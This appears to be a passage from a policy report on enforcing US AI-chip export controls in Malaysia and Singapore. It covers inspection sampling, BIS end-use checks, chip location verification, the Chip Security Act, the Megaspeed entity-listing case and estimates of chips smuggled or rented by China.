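| 10 (0.1%) | 14% | About 2,590 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 9,500 |

Repeated visits make missing chips more likely to be discovered. If 50 chips are missing all year and an inspector draws a fresh sample of 150 every quarter, the chance of finding at least one missing rises from 53 per cent after the first visit to 95 per cent after the fourth.

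The number of chips an inspector needs to check depends much more on the share missing than on the size of the site. At a site with 100,000 chips, checking 150 will detect a 2 per cent loss about 95 per cent of the time, but a loss of that size is 2,000 chips. To have the same chance of detecting a loss of 200 chips there, the inspector would have to check nearly 1,500.

These figures hold only if the sample is spread across the whole site. Many servers hold eight chips, so checking 19 servers would cover 152 chips. But if the 200 missing chips were removed as 25 complete servers, that check would find a gap only about a third of the time. A random sample of 150 chips would involve about 140 servers, which would take one team roughly three working days at ten minutes per server.

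A single gap may come from a clerical error or an unrecorded repair, so it doesn't prove diversion. It is still a reason to ask for the documents and, if they don't explain the gap, to count everything.

Even a perfect count cannot detect remote access. If a company in Hangzhou rents 2,000 of the 10,000 chips over the network, those chips will still be in their racks in Johor with the right serial numbers, and location reports will correctly place them there. Only the checks on users, through contracts, accounts and usage records, can find that company.

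### Visits by host officials

Unlike private auditors, host officials can enter without the tenant's agreement if their own law or the site's permit allows it. They can also compare the chips' serial numbers with customs declarations and tax claims. Checking serial numbers takes much less expertise than working out whose program is running, so a small team could quickly learn to do it. The team would need suppliers to provide the lists.

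Inspectors should visit at short notice. If they announce a date weeks ahead, they mainly learn what the site looks like on that date. Operators may object that unannounced visitors endanger security and disturb customers. A workable compromise is to agree on identity checks, escorts and safety rules in advance and keep only the date and the sample secret.

### BIS end-use checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out 1,840 inspections, which it calls end-use checks, in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Of these, 54 took place before BIS decided on a licence. The other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications, in which an officer visits the buyer after delivery. These figures cover every kind of controlled item, and BIS doesn't say how many of the checks concerned AI chips.

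A verification starts in the United States. A specialist goes through shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to choose high-risk shipments, and notifies an export control officer, usually one posted at a US embassy or consulate. The officer visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and how the buyer uses them. The specialist then recommends one of three ratings:

- favourable, if the buyer is complying with the licence and the rules;
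- unfavourable, if there are signs of diversion or another violation;
- unverified, if the officer couldn't finish the check, for example because the buyer wouldn't cooperate or the officer couldn't find it.

After either of the last two ratings, BIS is supposed to add the company to a watch list, open an investigation, or both.

Very few officers do this work. Axios (2025) reported in June 2025 that BIS had 12 export control officers abroad and wanted 30. In February 2026, a member of Congress put the number at 11 (IANS, 2026). In July 2026, the head of BIS testified that it had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas and asked for money to raise that to 65 (Kessler, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The figure of 25 may include funded but unfilled posts, or staff other than export control officers.

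The 11 or 12 officers posted abroad made about 88 per cent of the 2025 checks. That is around 140 checks each, or nearly three a week, often in several countries. BIS has since added licence requirements for AI chips going to five more countries, so the officers have more shipments to choose from. A host country should not assume that a US officer has visited any particular data centre.

### Checks that never happened, and checks nobody used

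The best public evidence on failed checks concerns China and Hong Kong. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covers exports to both in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. BIS selected 642 of about 9.3 million exports for a post-shipment verification, or one in every 14,600. At the time of the audit, 99 of these checks were still open in its tracking system.

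BIS had never carried out 23 of the 99 checks. Officers had completed most of the other 76, but nobody had rated and closed them on time, and half had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases BIS had failed to add a Chinese company to its watch list after an unsatisfactory result. The tracking system couldn't alert anyone to overdue checks, and managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. BIS accepted the recommendations and added the missing companies to the list or opened investigations.

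Checks in Malaysia or Singapore may go better because their governments are more willing to cooperate. But an inspection anywhere is useless if no one acts on its result. A host that sets up its own visits should decide beforehand who receives the results, who can order a full count, and what the deadlines are.

Host governments can also block a check, and for years BIS had trouble arranging visits in China. Under a policy of October 2022, if the host government blocks a requested check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to its Unverified List. Suppliers to a listed company need extra paperwork and can't use licence exceptions. After a further 60 days, BIS can move the company to the much stricter Entity List. Kurland (2024), then a senior BIS enforcement official, told the Senate that BIS had added 63 parties to the Unverified List in 2023, including 31 in China for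 failing to schedule checks in time.

This policy puts pressure on the host through its companies, including those that would have welcomed the inspectors. A host that dislikes having US officers in its data centres is therefore better off setting terms for the visits than refusing them. Its own officials could lead each visit, using the host's legal power to enter, with a BIS officer present because BIS often has shipment records that the host lacks. The host could also insist on keeping a copy of the results.

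### The validated end-user programme

In October 2024, BIS opened a programme that spares approved data centres a separate licence for each shipment and moves much of the checking to before delivery. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* required a track record, or at least a credible plan, on physical security, cyber security, staff vetting, US export law and human rights. The programme also involves regular reporting, and US officials review the site. According to Export Compliance Daily, the host government has to assure the US government that the technology will be "safe and secure".

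An operator in Johor had little use for this programme while AI chips could go to Malaysia without a licence, but it may want to consider joining now that each delivery needs one. The operator gets faster deliveries, and in return BIS gets regular information on a site that its officers might otherwise never visit. The programme is a poor fit for an operator that owns no servers, because such an operator can promise little about its tenants' equipment.

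Applicants should first ask BIS which version of the requirements applies, because the AI Diffusion Rule changed the programme in January 2025 and BIS undid those changes in November 2026. BIS can also revoke approval. In September 2025 it revoked the authorisations of foreign-owned chip factories in China, which then needed licences again. A lender therefore shouldn't assume that approval will last for the term of a loan.

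### Satellite images and power

Satellite images don't require anyone's consent, and they can show when a building is finished and roughly how much cooling it has. Epoch AI used them to help estimate the capacity of DayOne's Nusajaya campus, but they can't reveal the loss of a few hundred chips.

Power meters are more precise than images, but they can also miss small losses. At about 1.5 kilowatts per H100, 10,000 chips use 15 megawatts, and 200 missing chips would reduce that by 0.3 megawatts. Ordinary changes in workload easily hide a difference of that size. But if a tenant declared 10,000 working chips and the hall never draws more than 5 megawatts, it is worth visiting. Images and power readings are most useful for choosing which sites to inspect first.

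### Chips that report their location

The time a chip takes to answer a signal gives evidence of its location. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of round-trip delay.

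Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip's reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy. The method also can't reliably distinguish Johor from Batam or Singapore, because they are close together. It can help show that a chip hasn't gone to China, but inspectors still need an inventory to find out which hall it is in.

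Developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on existing Nvidia H100 chips, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. The tool could show which country a chip is in, though Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Customers choose whether to use it, so for now it mainly helps honest owners.

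### The Chip Security Act

A US bill could make some form of checking compulsory. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. It includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report. As of 9 December, neither chamber had held its final vote. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days.

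People often describe the Act as a tracking mandate, but the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 is more flexible. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes its main provisions:

- Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, reexport or transfer abroad.
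- The mechanism can be software, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits or inventories at the approved site would count.
- Also within a year, the department must write a rule on reporting to BIS when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip hasn't gone to a forbidden destination, or when there is evidence of tampering.
- The department may later require stronger mechanisms, though this could take about four years.

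If the final law keeps these terms and takes effect in December 2026, the first duties would begin by December 2027. The requirement applies when a chip moves or changes hands, so it seems to exclude chips already in a data hall in Johor until somebody sells or ships them. A host country that wants to check on those chips still needs its own inventory.

Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, and that a site with notice can prepare for them. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but the Commerce Department could fix it by requiring unannounced sample checks in the detailed rules. The reporting duty could also create a problem for operators, because BIS might not be able to tell a broken network link from a missing chip. Operators should therefore keep dated maintenance records and agree with suppliers on a deadline for restoring a connection.

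### Objections from suppliers and hosts

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a member of Congress who supports the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. The demonstration on H100s supports Foster's account but doesn't show how many false alarms a system would produce across hundreds of thousands of chips.

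Security is a more serious concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy group, argues that compulsory location checks would add weaknesses that attackers could use. In reply, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area). A designer could still add one voluntarily. The reply leaves the original concern partly unanswered, because even a simple program that answers signals from outside needs protection against attack.

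Some sites keep their servers off the internet for good reasons, so their chips can't respond to a landmark server elsewhere. On-site audits would suit these sites better. The bill allows for such audits, but the Commerce Department would decide which mechanism to accept.

Hosts and their companies may worry more about who controls the equipment. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article in an Indian technology magazine, argues that a compulsory system would make American AI hardware look as if the US government controls it. Supporters can answer that reporting a location doesn't let anyone switch a chip off. But Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to pass a check before they could connect. This gives hosts some reason to worry that location reporting is a first step towards remote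 control.

Supporters also offer hosts something in return. Companies that make tracking products argued in a letter that verification would bring faster export approvals, larger deals and access to more markets, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026). They would profit from a mandate, so their forecast needs some caution. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Cotton (2025), the senator who introduced the bill, proposed testing the technology in Malaysia, with priority customs clearance for chips that carry it and US help in screening the owners of new data centres.

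Malaysia could ask for those benefits in writing before agreeing to such a trial. It could also ask to run the landmark itself and receive every result at the same time as BIS, so that it relied less on Washington for information about equipment on its own territory. For the trial, the chips would need to report only that they were within a certain distance of the landmark, without revealing the hall or the customer.

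## Acting on suspected diversion: the Megaspeed case

When an inspection or customer check suggests diversion, governments and companies usually have to decide how to respond long before a court has established what happened. In the case of Megaspeed International, a Singapore compute provider, Nvidia, the US government, Malaysia and DayOne had taken steps against the company or a subsidiary by late November 2026, although US prosecutors had announced no charges.

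### How Megaspeed became a large buyer

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore offshoot of a Chinese games company. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that the company changed its name in March 2023, when Huang Le Limited became its owner. Huang Le is another name for Alice Huang, Megaspeed's managing director from March to November 2023. That November, a new Singapore company, Swiftdata, acquired all of Megaspeed. The timing alone proves nothing, but BIS's headquarters requirement took effect the same month, so an assessor would want to know who controlled Swiftdata.

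The public records did not reliably show who ran the business. They show Alice Huang as a director only until November 2023, but US officials describe her as chief executive in June 2025. When reporters visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, they found an interior design firm.

Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg count that Liang cites. That would buy about 106,000 chips at the price Indosat paid for its Jakarta racks, though prices vary and the total may include other equipment.

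Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, leased 18 megawatts from DayOne, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. That is enough for about 12,000 H100s, so most of the hardware was probably elsewhere. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix also ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, allegedly to buy Nvidia servers.

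Renting chips to Alibaba would not in itself have broken US law before the remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. If Apex only lent money and Speedmatrix owned the servers, Alibaba was a lender and a customer. But if Apex was the real buyer, the supplier would probably have needed a licence, because Apex's ultimate parent is in China. An investigator could use the financing agreement, the purchase contracts and both companies' accounts to establish who bought the servers.

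### The investigations

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The US Commerce Department opens an investigation after spotting suspicious activity |
| May 2025 | Its investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS agents and Singapore officers inspect Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang |
| 30 August 2025 | Alice Huang leaves, according to the company |
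| 12 November 2026 | Megaspeed says it has hired a US law firm to review its compliance |
| 17 November 2026 | The Commerce and Justice departments publish a joint statement on the case |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds seven companies to the Entity List |
| 24 November 2026 | Malaysia announces advice to data centres; DayOne starts contacting its lenders |

The Department of Justice (2026) published the joint statement after a week of press attention, some of it on Alice Huang's close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Justice Department now leads the criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department paused its own inquiry. BIS was still able to list the companies because a listing doesn't require a finished investigation.

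Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS listed it, but other companies could easily have missed this. Nvidia's directory still showed Megaspeed as an official cloud partner at the time of the listing, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*. An operator should therefore ask the chip supplier directly whether it would still sell to a tenant, and get the answer in writing.

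Singapore's investigation also continues. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that the country helps the United States carry out checks, according to IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026). Koh reported that Singapore has barred Alice Huang from returning because she gave police inaccurate information.

### What is proved, alleged and denied

| Question | Established | Alleged or suspected | Reply |
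|---|---|---|---|
| Did Megaspeed divert chips to China? | No public proof | US officials are investigating whether it helped Chinese customers obtain restricted chips | Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says the press reports lack verifiable evidence |
| Did Alibaba use Megaspeed's chips? | Alibaba owns Apex | Speedmatrix ran chips for Alibaba at the YTL site; Apex helped finance servers | Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips |
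| Did Nvidia miss or ignore warning signs? | It stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 | A shareholder lawsuit challenges statements related to Megaspeed | Nvidia said in October 2025 that its own inquiry had found no reason to suspect diversion |

BIS cites a "significant risk" that the seven companies are or will become involved in a diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), but it has not accused them of a completed one. Alibaba's denial concerns the diversion of chips. It leaves open whether Alibaba used chips at the YTL site remotely, which could have been lawful.

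Nvidia told the New York Times about its inquiry four months after it had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Stopping sales is consistent with what it told the newspaper, since a supplier can do so as a precaution without having found a violation.

Megaspeed says its law firm will count all its chips and independently verify its compliance. The count will help if the law firm publishes each chip's serial number and location, or gives them to the authorities. It won't show who used the chips, and Megaspeed is paying for the review, so Malaysia and Singapore should ask for the underlying records as well as the conclusions.

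### Which companies BIS listed

BIS listed three companies under Malaysia, three under Singapore and one under Thailand. The details below come from the official table, as reproduced in the Japanese news report *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

| Country heading | Company | Useful for screening |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | Three addresses, in Johor and Selangor |
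| Malaysia | PT Megaspeed International | The same three addresses |
| Malaysia | MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Four addresses, including a unit numbered next to one of Speedmatrix's |
| Singapore | Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Also listed as 7Road International |
| Singapore | Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Megaspeed's parent |
| Singapore | Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited | Alibaba subsidiary |
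| Thailand | Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Also listed as 7Road International |

Malaysia's trade ministry counts only Speedmatrix and MSFusion as Malaysian. According to the ministry, MIDA has no record of PT Megaspeed in Malaysia as a company, operator or tenant. Tan describes it as an Indonesian subsidiary, which fits the "PT" in its name, the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company. BIS may have listed it under Malaysia because of its addresses there. Operators in Indonesia should screen for it too, even though it is listed under Malaysia.

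Malaysiakini describes Speedmatrix as registered in Singapore, but both BIS and Malaysian company filings place it in Malaysia.

Operators should screen for the companies' addresses as well as their names. Speedmatrix and MSFusion list units B0342 and B0341 at Eko Galleria, a commercial complex in Johor. If a new company gives an address there, an operator should ask who owns and manages the company before leasing it space.

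For now the listing covers only the companies BIS named. Linklaters' *Commerce Department Enhances Entity List Restrictions* explains that the long-standing rule excludes other companies, even those in the same group. The listing won't extend to Alibaba even if the suspended Affiliates Rule returns in January 2027, because Alibaba owns Apex, not the other way round.

### What the listing stops

Since 23 November, anyone supplying the seven companies with any item subject to US export controls has needed a licence, which BIS will normally refuse. The requirement covers ordinary spare parts and software as well as AI chips, and applies to shipments from other countries and transfers within Malaysia.

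Goods already on their way that day can still arrive under the old terms until 23 December. This matters mainly for ordinary equipment, since AI chips bound for Malaysia have generally needed a licence since 19 November anyway. An operator that receives a delivery for Speedmatrix in December should check when the carrier loaded it and keep the shipping papers.

Providing floor space and electricity is not an export, so the listing alone doesn't require an operator to evict Speedmatrix. But BIS treats any dealing with a listed company as a warning sign, and General Prohibition 10 still applies if the operator knows of a past violation involving the servers.

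The listing doesn't directly affect the servers Megaspeed already has, which can keep running until they need parts that the company can't lawfully obtain. By the time BIS acted, Megaspeed had imported billions of dollars' worth of equipment, so the immediate effect was mostly on its future purchases and on other companies' willingness to deal with it.

### Malaysia's advice and DayOne's exit

On 24 November, Malaysia's trade ministry said MIDA would advise every data-centre operator "not to host, lease space to, (or) provide services to" the seven companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. The advice therefore covers space and power, which the US listing does not restrict. Twelve days earlier, the trade minister could not cite a law under which to investigate Speedmatrix. BIS's warning that it might penalise countries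 that tolerate evasion probably helped change the government's approach.

The advice isn't binding, but operators have a strong reason to follow it, because they need MIDA's approval to build or expand. Having followed it may still be a weak defence if a tenant sues. A lease might allow termination when the law forbids the service, but the ministry has only recommended ending it. Operators should check the lease before sending a termination notice, and can ask MIDA for a formal order if they need one.

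DayOne began telling lenders on 24 November that it was moving to end Speedmatrix's 18-megawatt contract, reportedly within 90 days. The contract is small, so losing it should do DayOne little damage. Because DayOne acted after the listing, it also had a public reason that it could easily explain to its banks and other tenants.

If the 90 days started on 24 November, they will end on 22 February 2027, five days after the deadline for existing data centres to obtain a remote-access licence. DayOne therefore still has to find out who uses the servers, despite the planned exit. If H100s filled the 18 megawatts, Chinese companies would pass the threshold by using just over 6 per cent of them.

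### The first days after a suspicion

An operator can take the most urgent steps before it knows whether the suspicion is true:

1. Stop automatic deletion of records, and copy delivery notes, exit passes, visitor lists, power readings and camera footage.
2. Record the serial number and position of every AI chip in the tenant's space, with an independent witness.
3. Stop servers leaving the site, as far as the lease or a court order allows.
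4. Take legal advice, then inform the host authority, and consider a disclosure to BIS.
5. Tell lenders what has happened and what it may cost.
6. Ask the compute provider to suspend the accounts under suspicion.

Camera footage should be saved first, because many systems overwrite it within weeks. The compute provider needs to save its login and job records at the same time, since the operator usually has no copy. Both companies should keep the originals unaltered and record who copied them and when.

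Staff also need a clear instruction not to rewrite old files and, if they remember something useful later, to write a new note with the current date. In a separate smuggling case, US prosecutors allege that after officials detained a shipment of chips, one defendant directed discussions about a story that would get the chips released (Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*).

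Freezing equipment is harder because the operator usually doesn't own it. A tenant could sue an operator that locked up its servers without a legal right. The lease can reduce this risk by requiring several days' notice and a list of serial numbers before any server leaves the building. If the tenant won't wait, the operator can seek a court order or alert the authorities, which may have their own power to seize the goods or stop them at the border.

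Cutting the power harms innocent customers and can erase data in a server's memory that investigators may need. If the provider suspends an account instead, it should keep the account's data.

Lenders need early notice of suspected diversion because their legal exposure depends partly on what they know. A useful notice states the tenant's share of revenue, the amount of power it rents and the operator's plan for the servers, and separates established facts from allegations. A bank that took the servers as security for a loan to the compute provider might have to sell chips that few buyers could lawfully receive to recover its money.

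### What should happen to the installed chips?

Ending a lease solves the operator's problem without settling where the chips go.

| Option | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them running under supervision | Officials know where they are | A forbidden user may keep benefiting |
| Switch them off and seal them in place | Stops the use and preserves evidence | Needs consent or a legal order, and somebody must pay for the space |
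| Sell them to an approved buyer | The owner recovers some of its money | A sale within Malaysia generally needs a US licence |
| Return them to the supplier | Puts them back under the supplier's control | The supplier must agree, and the shipment may need US and Malaysian permission |
| Let the tenant take them away | Fastest for the operator | Officials may lose track of them |

Unless someone sets conditions, DayOne's termination is likely to lead to the last option. Speedmatrix will struggle to find another hall in Malaysia, because MIDA is advising every operator against hosting it. It would need a US licence to send its chips to sister companies in Singapore or Thailand, and BIS would normally refuse one. The owner could end up with expensive servers that it can't easily run anywhere, which would make selling them illegally more tempting.

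Apex may have a claim on some of the servers because of its financing. If it took possession, the servers would go to another listed company, so that transfer would also need a licence, which BIS would normally refuse.

The safest approach would be to switch off the suspected chips and seal them in place until the owner, Malaysia and BIS agree on a buyer or destination. A company with a US headquarters could be a convenient buyer because it can qualify for the exemption from the five-country requirement. But if a past violation is known, the parties should get BIS's permission before anyone sells or moves the chips. Malaysia could support this by adding to its advice that operators should give the ministry the chips' serial numbers and destination before releasing any AI chips that belong to a listed company.

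### The legal force of each response

| Response | Who decides | What they need | Who has to comply | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee of US departments | Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that there is a significant risk | Anyone supplying items under US export controls | Penalties for supplying without a licence |
| Malaysian advice | The trade ministry and MIDA | No fixed standard of proof | Nobody, as a matter of law | Possible trouble with later approvals |
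| US prosecution | Prosecutors bring charges; a court decides guilt | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | The defendants | Prison, fines and loss of equipment |
| Ending a lease | The operator | Whatever the contract requires | Operator and tenant | Damages if the operator had no right to end it |

Prosecution is the most powerful response and the slowest. In the separate smuggling case, one defendant faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million if convicted. The authorities seized more than $50 million of chips, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). Listing a company doesn't allow the authorities to imprison anyone or confiscate servers, but the listing took effect the day BIS made it public.

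Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and says it will "seek all legal avenues", according to *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026). Alibaba has reason to complain about the procedure. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published no specific incident that Apex could answer. The committee adds a company by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, according to BIS, so a single department can keep a company on the list. US law also largely shields export-control decisions from ordinary court review.

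The argument for acting on risk is that chips can disappear much faster than prosecutors can prepare a trial. The Megaspeed investigation began in 2024, and no charges had been announced when BIS listed the companies. If BIS had waited for a conviction, suppliers could have kept selling the companies anything that didn't already need a licence.

A host government can reasonably treat a listing as enough reason to pause new business, inspect the site and stop chips from leaving, but it needs its own evidence before it punishes anyone. Operators should make a listing one of the grounds for suspension in every new lease.

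## Deciding how strict to be: effects and costs

A host government that wants fewer cases like Megaspeed can write stricter rules. Most of the security benefit would go to the United States, while companies in the host country would bear much of the cost. The host gains a more reliable supply of AI chips and a lower risk of the penalties BIS has threatened against countries that tolerate diversion. To decide how strict to be, it needs a rough estimate of how much diversion occurs and how much investment it could lose.

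### Estimates of smuggled and rented computing

Researchers often measure computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match a group of chips at 8-bit calculations. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimate how much computing power smugglers have moved into China. The Institute for Progress, another US think tank, has estimated how much Chinese companies rent abroad, and a Russian news report, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), gives the institute's figures. The online analysis *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* tries only to set upper and lower limits.

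| Source | What it covers | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Institute for Progress, in ServerNews | Rented abroad in 2026 | 1 million H100 equivalents | Not reported |
| *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* | Rented from clouds with US chips | None | About 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents |

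Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling from both ends of the route. At the supply end, it added up the chips allegedly diverted, according to indictments and press investigations, and reached almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. It then adjusted this total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The adjustment for undetected smuggling affects the estimate most. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of all diversion, but thought anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. Each detected chip would represent 1.25 smuggled chips at the highest rate and ten at the lowest. Nobody has measured the true rate, so Epoch AI relied partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

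Two cases make up nearly 90 per cent of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. The other involves Megaspeed, which Bloomberg reported had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equal to about 86,000. Epoch AI's list includes the missing 50,000, although its model allows that none of them may have gone to China. The missing chips are newer and faster than H100s and account for almost two-fifths of the alleged total, so the count that Megaspeed has promised could change the estimate considerably.

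At the Chinese end, Epoch AI estimated sales by multiplying the number of resellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 resellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. This follows a method from CNAS, which also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable, and several sellers may have been advertising the same chips.

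The supply-end method gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100 equivalents, and the reseller method gave about 700,000. The agreement between these estimates is somewhat reassuring, but they are not fully independent because some of the same cases appear in both.

Malaysia can also check for diversion by comparing its trade statistics with China's. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap, because smugglers would hide the servers from Malaysian customs but have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, as Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale of the chips inside. The gap could also be innocent, since the two countries may classify goods differently and Malaysia may record servers that travel through Singapore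 as exports to Singapore. Malaysia's trade ministry could investigate at little cost by asking China for the import records behind the largest differences, though China may refuse.

Rented computing is harder to estimate because it leaves no trade record. The Institute for Progress put all the computing available to China at 4.6 million H100 equivalents in 2026, including Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign clouds. It expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with the rented part growing from 1 million (a little over a fifth of the total) to 2.8 million (almost a third). The think tank made this forecast in October 2026, before the remote-access rule, so it is best read as a guess at what Chinese companies would have rented without the rule.

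The 9 million in the last row of the table is an upper limit on what they could have rented. It is the total of about 20 million H100 equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025, minus those that went to China, to companies that don't sell cloud computing, or to the leading US AI developers. Most of the 9 million presumably serve customers with no link to China.

Even the middle estimate for rented computing, 1 million H100 equivalents, looks uncertain when compared with the capacity of a single site. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026), an economist's analysis, puts two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand in South-East Asia. That would be about 670,000 H100 equivalents for the whole region, yet DayOne's main Johor campus alone may hold 584,000, according to the satellite-based estimate described earlier. Either the campus holds far fewer AI chips than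 that estimate suggests, or much of it serves customers outside China, or Chinese companies rent more than the Institute for Progress estimates.

### How much Chinese AI depends on this computing

The Institute for Progress expected US-designed chips to provide about 65 per cent of China's computing in 2027. Chinese factories could not quickly replace them. According to Garcia Herrero, leading chips from Huawei and Cambricon perform 55 to 75 per cent below an H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI, cited by ServerNews, estimates that Huawei's entire output in 2026 will amount to less than 4 per cent of the computing power that Nvidia ships worldwide.

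But computing power doesn't translate directly into better models. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, yet finds Chinese models only about six and a half months behind. It attributes the small gap partly to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Cutting off rented chips would not stop distillation.

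Chinese developers have reported serious problems since the rule took effect. Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI warned that losing overseas computing could stretch its main release cycle from six months to more than a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. Z.ai's delay is weak evidence about the rule because Reuters reported it within days of the rule taking effect, when existing data centres still had almost three months to obtain a licence. Other causes probably contributed. Moonshot's warning is a forecast from a company that would like the rule relaxed.

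The spending plans of larger companies are better evidence, because changing them is costly. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. It is now considering giving Chinese suppliers up to half of its budget for buying and renting such chips. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes.

### What Malaysia could lose

Malaysia's investment authority, MIDA, approved RM123.5 billion (about US$31 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that this covered 86 projects and made up 35.2 per cent of all approved investment. The country's 117 data-centre projects have a combined maximum power demand of about 23.5 gigawatts. That is nearly 17 times the 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in the industry estimates cited earlier, so most of what Malaysia could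 lose has not been built yet.

Investors have examined such plans more closely since the US rule. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy active in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors were still in the market but had become "more selective", and that projects relying on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project, speaking anonymously from Shanghai, said up to half of the signed future capacity in South-East Asia "may not happen".

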